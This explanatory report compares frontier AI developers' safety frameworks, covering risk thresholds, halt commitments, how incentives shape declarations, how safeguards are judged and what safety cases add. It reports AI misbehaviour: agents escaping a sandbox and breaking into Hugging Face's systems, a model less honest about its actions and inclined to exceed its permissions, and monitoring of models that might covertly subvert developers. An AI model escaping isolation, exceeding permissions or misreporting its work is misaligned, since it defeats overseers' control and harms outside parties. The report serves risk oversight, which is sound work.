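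The "measurable" filter is the hardest to defend. A company can't enforce a threshold that it can't test, but a danger can be serious even if nobody knows how to measure it, and some may be serious for exactly that reason. OpenAI partly addresses this with its research list. Subjects on the list have no thresholds of their own, but they can affect what OpenAI must do for models that have crossed one. For instance, if OpenAI finds that a High model can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would still hold.

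Google DeepMind, by contrast, set a critical level for harmful manipulation, while acknowledging that research on the subject is at an early stage and that the level may change substantially. OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework* because the European code it was following lists manipulation among the risks companies must address. It still has no worked-out levels for manipulation and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

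Companies also disagree about how severe a harm must be to count. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts harms that cause thousands of deaths or more. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it uses California's figure of more than 50 deaths. An attack that killed 200 people would be severe under the second policy but not the first. Anthropic gives no number, and describes catastrophic risks as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems.

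The "net new" filter requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023. These baselines stay fixed as AI improves. Amazon instead looks for help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", as quoted by METR. Amazon's only example of a tool is internet search. If Amazon also counts rivals' models, a competitor's release could move a model back below its threshold, as it could under Meta's 2025 framework.

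Even with a fixed baseline, a competitor's release can weaken the safeguards a model requires without changing the model's classification. Google DeepMind considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

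### The current frameworks compared

The table shows what each company does about biological weapons, the only danger that all six published frameworks listed address. The Microsoft, Amazon and xAI entries are based on the texts that METR collected in December 2025.

| Developer | Threshold | Consequence for development | Consequence for release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: meaningful help that enables novices to create known threats | Continues under stronger security; a halt applies only at Critical | None outside the company until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | The chief executive or a designee, with advice from an internal group; the board can reverse the decision |
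| Anthropic (July 2026) | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, known weapons with catastrophic potential | Continues; promised delays depend on competitors and concern more capable models | Allowed with protections at least as strong as the company's existing ones | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | Continues if the weights are secure enough | Only after a review accepts the remaining risk | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
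| Microsoft | High: meaningful help for a medium-skilled person with a known threat, or for an expert with a new one | Pauses if Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate the risk | Allowed once mitigations bring the risk down to medium; otherwise pauses | Microsoft, on its own assessment |
| Amazon | Expert-level instruction that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon | No condition for halting | None until safeguards are adequate | Amazon, on its own evaluations |
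| xAI | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | No condition for halting | Only if the model stays below that rate | xAI, on its own test |
| Zhipu AI | No framework in METR's comparison; the company is to set its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments | None if it cannot keep risks below those thresholds | The same | Zhipu AI |

Zhipu AI is the Chinese company in the table, though none of the twelve frameworks METR compares is from a Chinese company. Zhipu has not published a threshold for what counts as dangerous, so outsiders currently can't check whether it is keeping its promise not to develop dangerous models.

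At OpenAI, the consequences of a High rating depend on the area. If a model is rated High in biology, OpenAI must tighten security during development and have safeguards against misuse before giving outsiders access. The same requirements apply to a High rating in cybersecurity, which also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it on a large scale inside the company, because a model skilled at hacking might get around the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control it. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the tighter security.

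None of these ratings stops training. OpenAI would halt training only at the Critical level, where a model creates a new kind of threat instead of adding to an existing one.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its internal advisory group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, which OpenAI explicitly says cannot "filibuster". The real check on leadership is the board, which can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, two executives ordinarily make the decision, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose.

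Microsoft sorts models into four levels, from low to critical, and aims to keep the risk at medium after mitigations. Its promise to pause is the broadest in the table, since it covers both development and deployment and applies to any risk the company finds through the framework and cannot sufficiently mitigate.

Amazon sets one critical threshold in each area. If a model crosses it, Amazon adds safeguards and tests the model again, for example to see whether malicious users can still reliably access the dangerous capability. If they can, Amazon withholds the model.

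xAI starts at the other end. It doesn't first ask whether the underlying model has a dangerous ability, but measures how the model behaves when people ask for forbidden help. This gives a clear number, and a company can't easily argue its way around a number. But the number is only as good as the list of questions. An answer rate of 4% could be harmless, or it could include the one answer that an attacker needed.

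xAI's other limits are less demanding. To guard against loss of control, it requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, the same test of honesty under pressure that Meta uses, so a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. For cyberattacks, xAI had set no threshold when METR made its comparison. It relied on refusals, on the grounds that outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional.

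### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind gives the fullest account of how a company can continue to develop and release models past a threshold. It identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities a model would need for each, which it calls a critical capability level. Three levels cover misuse: one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one for cyberattacks and one for manipulation. Two more cover AI research. A model reaches the higher one if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

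In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers help with weapons, and the other covers models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind could not rule out their undermining human control.

The company also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, to allow for progress between assessments. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually involves applying mitigations. But if they conclude that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, they may only adjust the alert threshold. That is sensible after a false alarm, but it also lets the company change the threshold that triggers its own response.

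Google DeepMind must assess a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if the model has become meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It can skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers only if the reviewers would accept the risk even assuming the model had reached a threshold.

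If the assessment shows that the model has reached a level, staff develop safeguards and test them, for instance by trying to trick the model into helping. They then estimate the remaining risk, considering how widely the company plans to release the model and how often people have attempted that kind of misuse. For a critical level, they must also write a safety case. The company can release the model only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

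For the two AI research levels and the new one for stealth, this review must also come before "high-risk" internal use, such as using the model to automate AI research or build the company's own security systems. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had applied the rule for AI research to "large scale" internal use. The new wording fits the danger better, since even a small team could do serious harm by giving an untrustworthy model control of the company's security. It also leaves Google DeepMind to decide which uses are high-risk.

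Google DeepMind has become less explicit about what happens if mitigations aren't ready. In the original Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, the company wrote that it would put further deployment or development on hold, or take extra steps to make sure that models did not reach a critical level unprotected. By February 2025 the commitment was weaker, and AGORA's text of *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) states only that a response plan "may involve" such a hold. The descriptions of response plans in the September 2025 and April 2026 versions don't mention a hold.

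The remaining provisions are conditions for going ahead. The strictest applies to release outside the company, which can't happen until the reviewers accept the risk. Further development depends only on security. Google DeepMind recommends a level of protection against theft for each critical level, using a scale devised by the research organization RAND. For biological weapons, it recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals but not against the most capable states, reasoning that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it.

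However, it doesn't always have to meet its own recommendation. It may continue if it judges its security adequate for another reason, such as matching the protection of similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. A company could meet the first condition even if security were poor across the industry.

METR counted Google DeepMind among the eight developers with conditions for halting development. The passage it quoted is an earlier version of these acceptance rules and contains no promise to stop. One can fairly infer a halt from the rules, because a model that fails the conditions does not qualify for further development, but this inference covers only failures of security. The rules allow Google DeepMind to continue training a model whose safeguards against misuse don't work at all, as long as it keeps the model inside the company and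 protects the weights.

The 2026 version is firmer in one respect. The 2025 text introduced the conditions with "if, for example", so they only illustrated what might make a risk acceptable. The new text drops "for example", which makes them requirements. It is still unclear who applies them, because the governance section is a single paragraph that names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, finds that the update improves the framework overall but describes this section as thin and criticizes the continued reliance on internal judgement. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims", but does not promise, to share relevant information with government authorities.

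### One model under the different rules

Suppose a model significantly helps a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, but doesn't help experts make a new one. It only gives advice and cannot carry out the work itself.

OpenAI would most likely rate this model High, since it counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. The model would not be Critical, which requires that it help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without human involvement. OpenAI could keep training the model under tighter security and would need safeguards before releasing it. Under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the same model would be in the middle of three tiers.

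The model's description also matches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons almost word for word, provided the weapon could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic would keep its existing protections, which include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), access controls and monitoring for new ways to trick the model. It would not have to delay training.

Microsoft's rating depends on how skilled the person using the model is. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to someone of medium skill, such as a person with an education in science or engineering. It rates the model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with low skill. In either case, Microsoft must reduce the risk to medium or pause.

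Google DeepMind would need to estimate the harm before it could classify the model. If the model's help added expected harm on a severe scale, the model would be at the critical level for weapons, and the company would need a safety case before release. If the likely harm was significant but not severe, the model would be at the tracked level, where the company must review the remaining risk but doesn't need a safety case. Two teams could agree on what the model can do but classify it differently because they disagree about how many people would try to use it and how far they would get.

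Amazon might not classify the model as dangerous, because its threshold requires that a non-expert be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 5% to 20% would provide significant help without making success reliable. xAI would release the model if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions, regardless of who benefits from the help. Under Meta's 2026 test, the model would probably be rated High.

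Most of these companies would recognize the model as dangerous, and none would have to stop developing it if its security and safeguards were good enough. Their responses would differ if the safeguards against misuse were not ready in time. Microsoft would have to pause both development and release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon would hold back the release but could continue training. xAI would have to wait until the model's score improved. Anthropic does not prescribe an automatic halt for this case, although it says it would strongly consider a pause in cases its specific commitments do not cover. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would have to decide.

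The companies would disagree more about the opposite kind of model, one that helps experts create a highly dangerous new weapon but doesn't help novices. OpenAI and Microsoft would both rate it Critical. OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, while Microsoft would pause if it could not mitigate the risk. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of requests and recommend ways for governments to detect such threats early. But the model might not reach Amazon's threshold, which concerns non-experts, or Google DeepMind's, which concerns people with low to medium resources.

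## Why does a promise to halt push thresholds towards extreme outcomes?

In most of these frameworks, developers promise to halt only the most dangerous models. OpenAI would halt training only at its Critical level, and Meta's old promise to stop covered only a model that did something no other model could do. Incentives could explain this pattern. The more a developer would lose by responding to a danger, the more certain and serious that danger must be before the developer will commit to respond. Halting work on a leading model is about the most expensive response a company can promise.

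### When a response is worth its cost

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe that would cost society $L$. If nobody responds, the expected loss is $pL$. A response that removes a fraction $r$ of this loss saves $rpL$, so if it costs $K$, it is worthwhile when

$$rpL > K, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{K}{rL}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A halt causes a loss of 100 and removes all of the risk, while a good set of mitigations causes a loss of 5 and removes 80% of it. The halt is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 10%, and the mitigations are worthwhile if it is above 0.625%, a threshold one-sixteenth as high.

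That comparison flatters the halt, because it assumes that the alternative is to do nothing. If the mitigations are available, the halt has to justify its extra cost of 95 by removing the last 20% of the risk. It does so only when

$$p > \frac{100 - 5}{(1 - 0.8) \times 1000} = 47.5\%$$

If the mitigations remove just 30% of the risk, the halt becomes the better choice at a much lower probability.

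| Response | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile above | Halt is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good mitigations | 5 | 80% | 0.625% | 47.5% |
| Weak mitigations | 5 | 30% | about 1.7% | about 13.6% |
| Halt | 100 | 100% | 10% | – |

A halt makes most sense when the alternatives are poor, so companies have a respectable reason to promise one only when they cannot mitigate the risk.

The calculation so far includes everyone's losses, but a company mostly counts its own. It would lose a lot of revenue in a halt, but most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If it bears all the losses from its response but only a fifth of those from the catastrophe, its bar for good mitigations rises from 0.625% to about 3.1%, and its bar for a halt rises from 10% to 50%. It would never prefer the halt to good mitigations, even if it were certain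 that the catastrophe would otherwise happen. In reality, customers would bear some of the losses from a halt too, because they would have to wait for the model. The company's bar is too high only if it bears a smaller share of the losses from the catastrophe than of those from its response, which seems likely for a disaster that kills thousands of people.

The cost of a halt also depends on how long it lasts. If each month costs 10, a ten-month halt costs 100, but a two-week halt costs 5, no more than the mitigations. A company that promises to halt until it has safeguards, without knowing how to build them, cannot estimate what its promise will cost.

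### Karnofsky's tripwires

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) openly applies the same reasoning. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, uses "tripwire" to mean a capability that should trigger strong and possibly costly mitigations. He is not a neutral observer. In an earlier essay for the Carnegie Endowment, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy.

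Karnofsky argues that, in principle, the mitigations a tripwire triggers should prevent more expected harm than they cause, including the harm from delaying or restricting beneficial uses of AI. He calls this a high bar. In practice, he looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. He also required a plausible account of how the harm would occur, a capability that might emerge fairly soon, and a description precise enough to help people design tests.

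At the other extreme, he sees no clear need for a tripwire if quick, cheap measures would reduce the risk to a low level. Developers can take those measures as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible. In the formula, as $K$ approaches zero, so does the probability at which it makes sense to act.

The damage test visibly shapes Karnofsky's six tripwires. One of the two for cyberattacks is an AI that would raise a moderately resourced state's remote hacking abilities to the level of the top intelligence services, though he acknowledges that significant risks might emerge well below that level. The other is a dramatic acceleration in the discovery or use of valuable software flaws. For scale, he cites an estimate that the 2017 NotPetya attack caused $10 billion in damage. He considers the case for both cyber tripwires weaker than for some of the others. He uses fraud as an example of a threat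 that can fail the test altogether, because banks might invest enough in detection after the first incidents to prevent most of the damage.

When the potential loss is large enough, a tripwire can also be set at a lower chance of success. Karnofsky thinks biological weapons could plausibly cause trillions of dollars in damage. His example tripwire in the Carnegie essay is crossed when an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months would have more than a 10% chance of success with the model's help.

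### How the cost of a halt can distort a policy

When a company drafts its policy, it may set a higher threshold, for instance by requiring that a model make a catastrophe possible, not just easier. Anyone can read that threshold and object to it. The higher threshold may also be right, since a regulator with no commercial interest would reserve a halt for worse cases than those that call for a content filter.

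Once a policy is in force, the company may wait too long to declare that a model has reached a threshold. Companies are rarely certain that a model has a dangerous ability, so they must decide how likely it must be before they act. Suppose that a model with the ability would cause an expected loss of 200, and keep the costs from the earlier example. Good mitigations are then worthwhile once there is about a 3% chance that the model has the ability, while a halt is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%. A company can therefore comfortably apply mitigations because it "cannot rule out" the ability, but it will want something closer to proof before it halts, even if its policy does not require proof.

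A company may also read the same evidence more leniently, and tests of dangerous abilities leave plenty of room for this. As the Carnegie Endowment explains, a model may pass a test because it has memorized similar tasks, or fail a test it could have passed because the testers did not prompt it well or give it the right tools. If a pass would stop the company's most important project, even honest staff have a reason to look hard for memorization after a pass and little reason to try better prompts after a failure.

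Setting a high threshold does less damage than declaring a crossing late or interpreting the evidence leniently. A company that openly reserves its halt for extreme cases can still be truthful about what its models can do. But if it explains away evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, it falsely reassures governments and other developers.

### What companies did when only safeguards were at stake

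The most direct evidence that this happens comes from Anthropic. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic partly justified the February 2026 rewrite of its policy by saying the old version had created perverse incentives. Reaching the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly mitigations or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached them.

This argument deserves some weight because it casts doubt on Anthropic's own assessments. But Anthropic was defending its decision to drop a burdensome promise, and it described a pressure rather than a model it had misclassified. It did not make the argument when it announced the new policy. There it admitted to a different temptation. It had not yet defined its higher safeguards and could have made them easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. A company that finds a response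 too burdensome can therefore weaken the response without changing the threshold.

If companies hesitate to declare a threshold reached because halting is costly, they should be more willing to do so when the only consequence is a set of safeguards. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly did this without proof that a model had crossed the threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections (the third of its AI Safety Levels) before it had determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required these protections unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them.

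The protections were substantial. They included more than 100 security controls, as well as classifiers that blocked a narrow class of weapons-related requests. But Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only moderate computing costs, and it later said that it had put all the protections in place at reasonable cost to the company. It could also remove the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them, so a mistaken declaration would have cost the company little and could have been reversed.

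OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had activated the safeguards, including refusals and a system that flags suspicious requests for expert review. OpenAI then applied the same precaution to GPT-5.

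In February 2026, OpenAI treated a launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time because it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had reached the threshold. It released the model with monitoring and reserved the advanced capabilities for trusted users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left out the doubt in his announcement, writing that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

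These cases fit the incentive argument well, but OpenAI did not declare the cyber threshold reached at the first sign of danger. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI still rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, though it expected models to reach that level soon. It gave the next Codex model the same rating in its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*, while calling it "very capable" in cybersecurity. Perhaps the tests did separate these models from GPT-5.3-Codex. But safeguards also inconvenience paying customers, and outsiders cannot tell how much this influenced OpenAI's timing.

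A company can even get some benefit from declaring that a model has reached a threshold. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and recommends that other developers do the same. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical blog post on the same launch, points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had met its own High standard for security. The post argues that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim to have met it. A company's willingness to declare a threshold reached is less impressive if it can satisfy the resulting requirements so loosely.

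Provisional wording can also let a company avoid technically breaking a commitment. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had done this with an earlier commitment by treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without concluding that it was one.

This record can't isolate the effect of the burden that a halt imposes, because that would require equally uncertain evidence about two thresholds, one that triggers safeguards and one that triggers a halt. For most of this period, models may have been too weak to approach a halting threshold, in which case it means little that nobody declared one reached. The clearest case since then is evidence against the argument. In August 2026, OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level that calls for a halt.

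### Other explanations for extreme thresholds

Companies might set high thresholds even if halting cost them nothing. One reason is the "net new" filter that Meta and OpenAI use, which excludes many lesser dangers before anyone chooses a response. The filter helps explain why even OpenAI's High level involves severe harm, but it doesn't explain the gap between High and Critical, because OpenAI applies it to both.

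Weak measurement is a better explanation for late declarations. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests but may still not be dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had become available by the time such studies finished. A company with no stake in the outcome would face the same problem.

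When tests are inconclusive, which way a company errs also depends on how burdensome the required response is. Anthropic resolved its doubts about Claude Opus 4 by adding safeguards when these were manageable. Under the incentive argument, the same doubts would have led it to hold off on acting if the required response had been a pause. Weak tests and burdensome responses therefore reinforce each other, since conclusive results would leave a company little room to be lenient.

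Companies may also have reserved halts for the worst cases on purpose, as Karnofsky's approach would recommend. We can't tell from a high threshold whether a company did this or acted out of self-interest, because a public-spirited planner and a selfish company would both raise the threshold when the response requires giving up more. The selfish company would raise it further, but nobody knows the true probabilities and losses well enough to say where the threshold should have been.

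In April 2026, Meta dropped the "stop" label from its top level and made that level easier to trigger, as the incentive argument predicts. But because Meta made both changes at once, nobody can tell whether the milder response made the lower threshold possible. Meta also lowered the threshold for High, where the response changed much less. That looks more like a general redesign than a company lowering one threshold because it no longer feared the consequence of crossing it.

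Less drastic responses make lower thresholds easier to accept, but they do not guarantee that a company will adopt them. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it softened the consequences of crossing a threshold, yet it also removed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. In the old policy, that threshold described a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. According to Williams and Freund, the new policy kept only the equivalent of the higher one.

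### Designing thresholds that developers will admit to reaching

One remedy is several levels with gradually stronger responses. Semafor described Anthropic's old pause commitment as a binary trigger. A company facing one large penalty has a strong reason to stay just below the threshold. OpenAI's first framework already had four levels, so a finding could have consequences without stopping development.

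Intermediate levels lead companies to act earlier but raise the threshold for halting even further. Suppose the company in the earlier example could also restrict release to vetted users, which costs 20 and removes 90% of the risk. This becomes better than ordinary mitigations at a probability of 15%, so the company takes a stronger step long before the 47.5% at which it would have halted. But it now halts only above 80%, because halting also has to be better than restricted release.

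A safety margin also lets a company act before a model reaches the threshold. By December 2025 OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, as Axios reported, and Anthropic had prepared its ASL-3 protections one model early. Such preparation shortens a halt, because the company already has most of its safeguards. It helps less if nobody knows how to build the safeguards. And if the early warning triggers a disruptive response, staff will have the same reason to avoid declaring that a model has reached the warning level.

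"Cannot rule out" rules shift the burden of proof, so that doubt about a model leads to action. Karnofsky proposes basing such rules on "limit evals", the hardest tests that developers could in principle run within about a year. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a real weapon. For cyberattacks, experts could use the model to try to break into the systems of organizations that agreed to take part. As a precedent, Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear bomb without classified information.

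A model that passed a limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but developers would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that they should assume a strong possibility that it has the ability and act accordingly. Limit evals also give designers of cheaper tests a definite target.

But these tests are slow and expensive, and no test can completely rule out a capability. Read literally, a "cannot rule out" rule would apply to every model, so someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough. If that decision could stop a company's main project, the old incentive returns.

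Anthropic's remedy was more drastic because it largely separated finding that the risk is too high from having to halt. In its new Risk Reports, Anthropic can say that the risk across the industry is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. This removes much of the reason to hide bad news, but Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the same public reaction as a pause.

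The remaining option is to have a body outside the company decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The Carnegie Endowment expects if-then commitments to depend in the long run on qualified auditors and regulation, and suggests that government AI safety institutes publish their own views on where tripwires should be. An outside body would have less reason than the company to delay a finding or excuse a test result, but it could not correct a threshold the company had set too high unless it also had the power to set thresholds.

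Anthropic now requires outside review of its Risk Reports in certain circumstances, which Williams and Freund consider narrow. The company argues that no well-established organizations exist to do the work more broadly. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organizations by committing to use them. Reviewers who depended on developers for access or income might still hesitate to deliver a verdict that would be expensive for those developers. A body that lost nothing from a halt could make the opposite mistake and stop models that safeguards would have made acceptably safe.

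## How does a developer decide that mitigations are good enough?

A company has to judge its safeguards before it releases a model or resumes development after a halt. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a procedure for this judgement that runs from the first tests of a model to the chief executive's decision. The procedure sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

### OpenAI's procedure

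Suppose OpenAI wants to add a new model to its chatbot and suspects the model has reached the High threshold for biology, meaning it could help a novice create a known biological threat.

OpenAI staff first test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best supporting software available, to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on release. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research. It doesn't have to follow the test scores, for instance if a test seems unreliable. If a model seems likely to cross the threshold, staff start work on safeguards before the group makes a formal finding.

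Staff then list the plausible ways this release could lead to severe harm. For example, a novice might ask for help with failed laboratory work, or a banned user might come back under new names. Staff choose safeguards for each route to harm, and for each safeguard they choose a way to measure how well it works and a score it has to reach. They might measure refusals by how much time and money experts need to get past them, and bans by how many new accounts a tester can open before anyone notices.

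OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on, a method it now calls flawed. It doesn't explain why, but a low score may show only that the model refuses direct questions.

Staff collect all this in a Safeguards Report, along with any weaknesses in the evidence and an estimate of the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the report against the model's abilities, the harm these could cause and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

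### Where "sufficiently minimize" leaves room

The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI has to interpret this phrase at nearly every step.

Staff first list the routes to harm, because a route that nobody has thought of gets no safeguard and is left out of the estimate of residual risk.

The target scores are also OpenAI's choice. Meta and xAI have published a few targets, such as a minimum refusal rate, but OpenAI describes only the kinds of measurement it might use and warns that its examples are not a checklist. Whatever the target, a test can support only a limited claim. If a safeguard blocks all of $n$ independent attempts, the true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

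$$\frac{3}{n}$$

A safeguard that blocks all 300 test requests could still fail 1% of the time. If users of the released model made 100,000 dangerous requests, 1,000 could succeed. The 1% bound also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but attackers look for whatever the testers missed.

Someone also has to judge how the safeguards combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusals fail against 10% of attackers and that monitoring, tested separately, misses 20% of attackers. If the two failures are unrelated, 2% of attackers succeed. But attackers who get past refusals are probably more skilled than the rest, so monitoring may miss more of them. If it misses 60% of them, 6% of attackers succeed, even though each safeguard might have passed its own test.

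OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while mitigating the risk. This makes sense when choosing between equally effective measures, but it also encourages the group to look for the smallest addition that would allow a launch.

Some of this flexibility is unavoidable, since one set of target scores would not suit both a public chatbot and a tool for a few vetted laboratories. But it also means that two careful groups could read the same Safeguards Report and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule.

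### Malicious users and misaligned models

OpenAI assesses safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful actions its developers did not intend. For each route to harm, it wants to be able to defend at least one of the claims in this table.

| Source of danger | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | The user cannot get dangerous help from the model | Experts need a lot of time and resources to get past the refusals |
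| Malicious user | Monitoring stops misuse before the harm becomes unacceptable | Reviewers detect staged misuse; engineers fix known weaknesses quickly |
| Malicious user | The people with access will not misuse the model | Identity checks keep banned users out; no abuse appears as access widens |
| Misaligned model | The model cannot carry out the harm by itself | The model fails long tasks without human direction |
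| Misaligned model | The model avoids harm even in unfamiliar situations | Testers fail to provoke deception; past use shows no sign of it |
| Misaligned model | The model follows instructions that rule out harm | The model does so in large, realistic tests |
| Misaligned model | Oversight catches harmful actions in time | Testers play the part of a hostile model, and the monitors notice |
| Misaligned model | The model lacks the access it would need | Attacks on its isolation fail |

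Outsiders usually can't misuse a model before its release unless they steal it, but a misaligned model can do harm as soon as its developer gives it tools, which often happens during training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Account bans and identity checks could not have helped, because no customer was involved.

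OpenAI has since added checks well before release. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company describes three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next:

- **Research.** The model trains and works in sandboxes without live internet access. OpenAI trusts its alignment least at this stage, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, to show whether the isolation holds.
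- **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Isolation protects less here, and the model's own alignment matters more.
- **External deployment.** The model becomes available more widely, and the safeguards against malicious users face their real test.

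Each stage allows the model to do more, so developers cannot assume that evidence from one stage applies to the next. A model's good behaviour in a sealed sandbox is weak evidence of what it would do with an employee's credentials.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, because its own tests showed that the model was poorly aligned. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to exceed its permission. Altman also said the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel, so the case does not show what it would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

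### What a safety case adds

Google DeepMind requires a safety case for its critical levels. A safety case is a structured argument for why a developer's protections and test results show that the risk is acceptable, whereas a Safeguards Report can be little more than a list of them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to AI development as well as deployment.

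OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research have agreed on an assessment that illustrates the structure. The worry is that a model might covertly work against its developers without their noticing. Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

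Laying out the claims shows how they depend on one another, which would be easy to miss in a list of test results. A clean record of internal use is weak evidence if monitors could not have detected an attempt, so a critic who disproves the fourth claim also weakens the third.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

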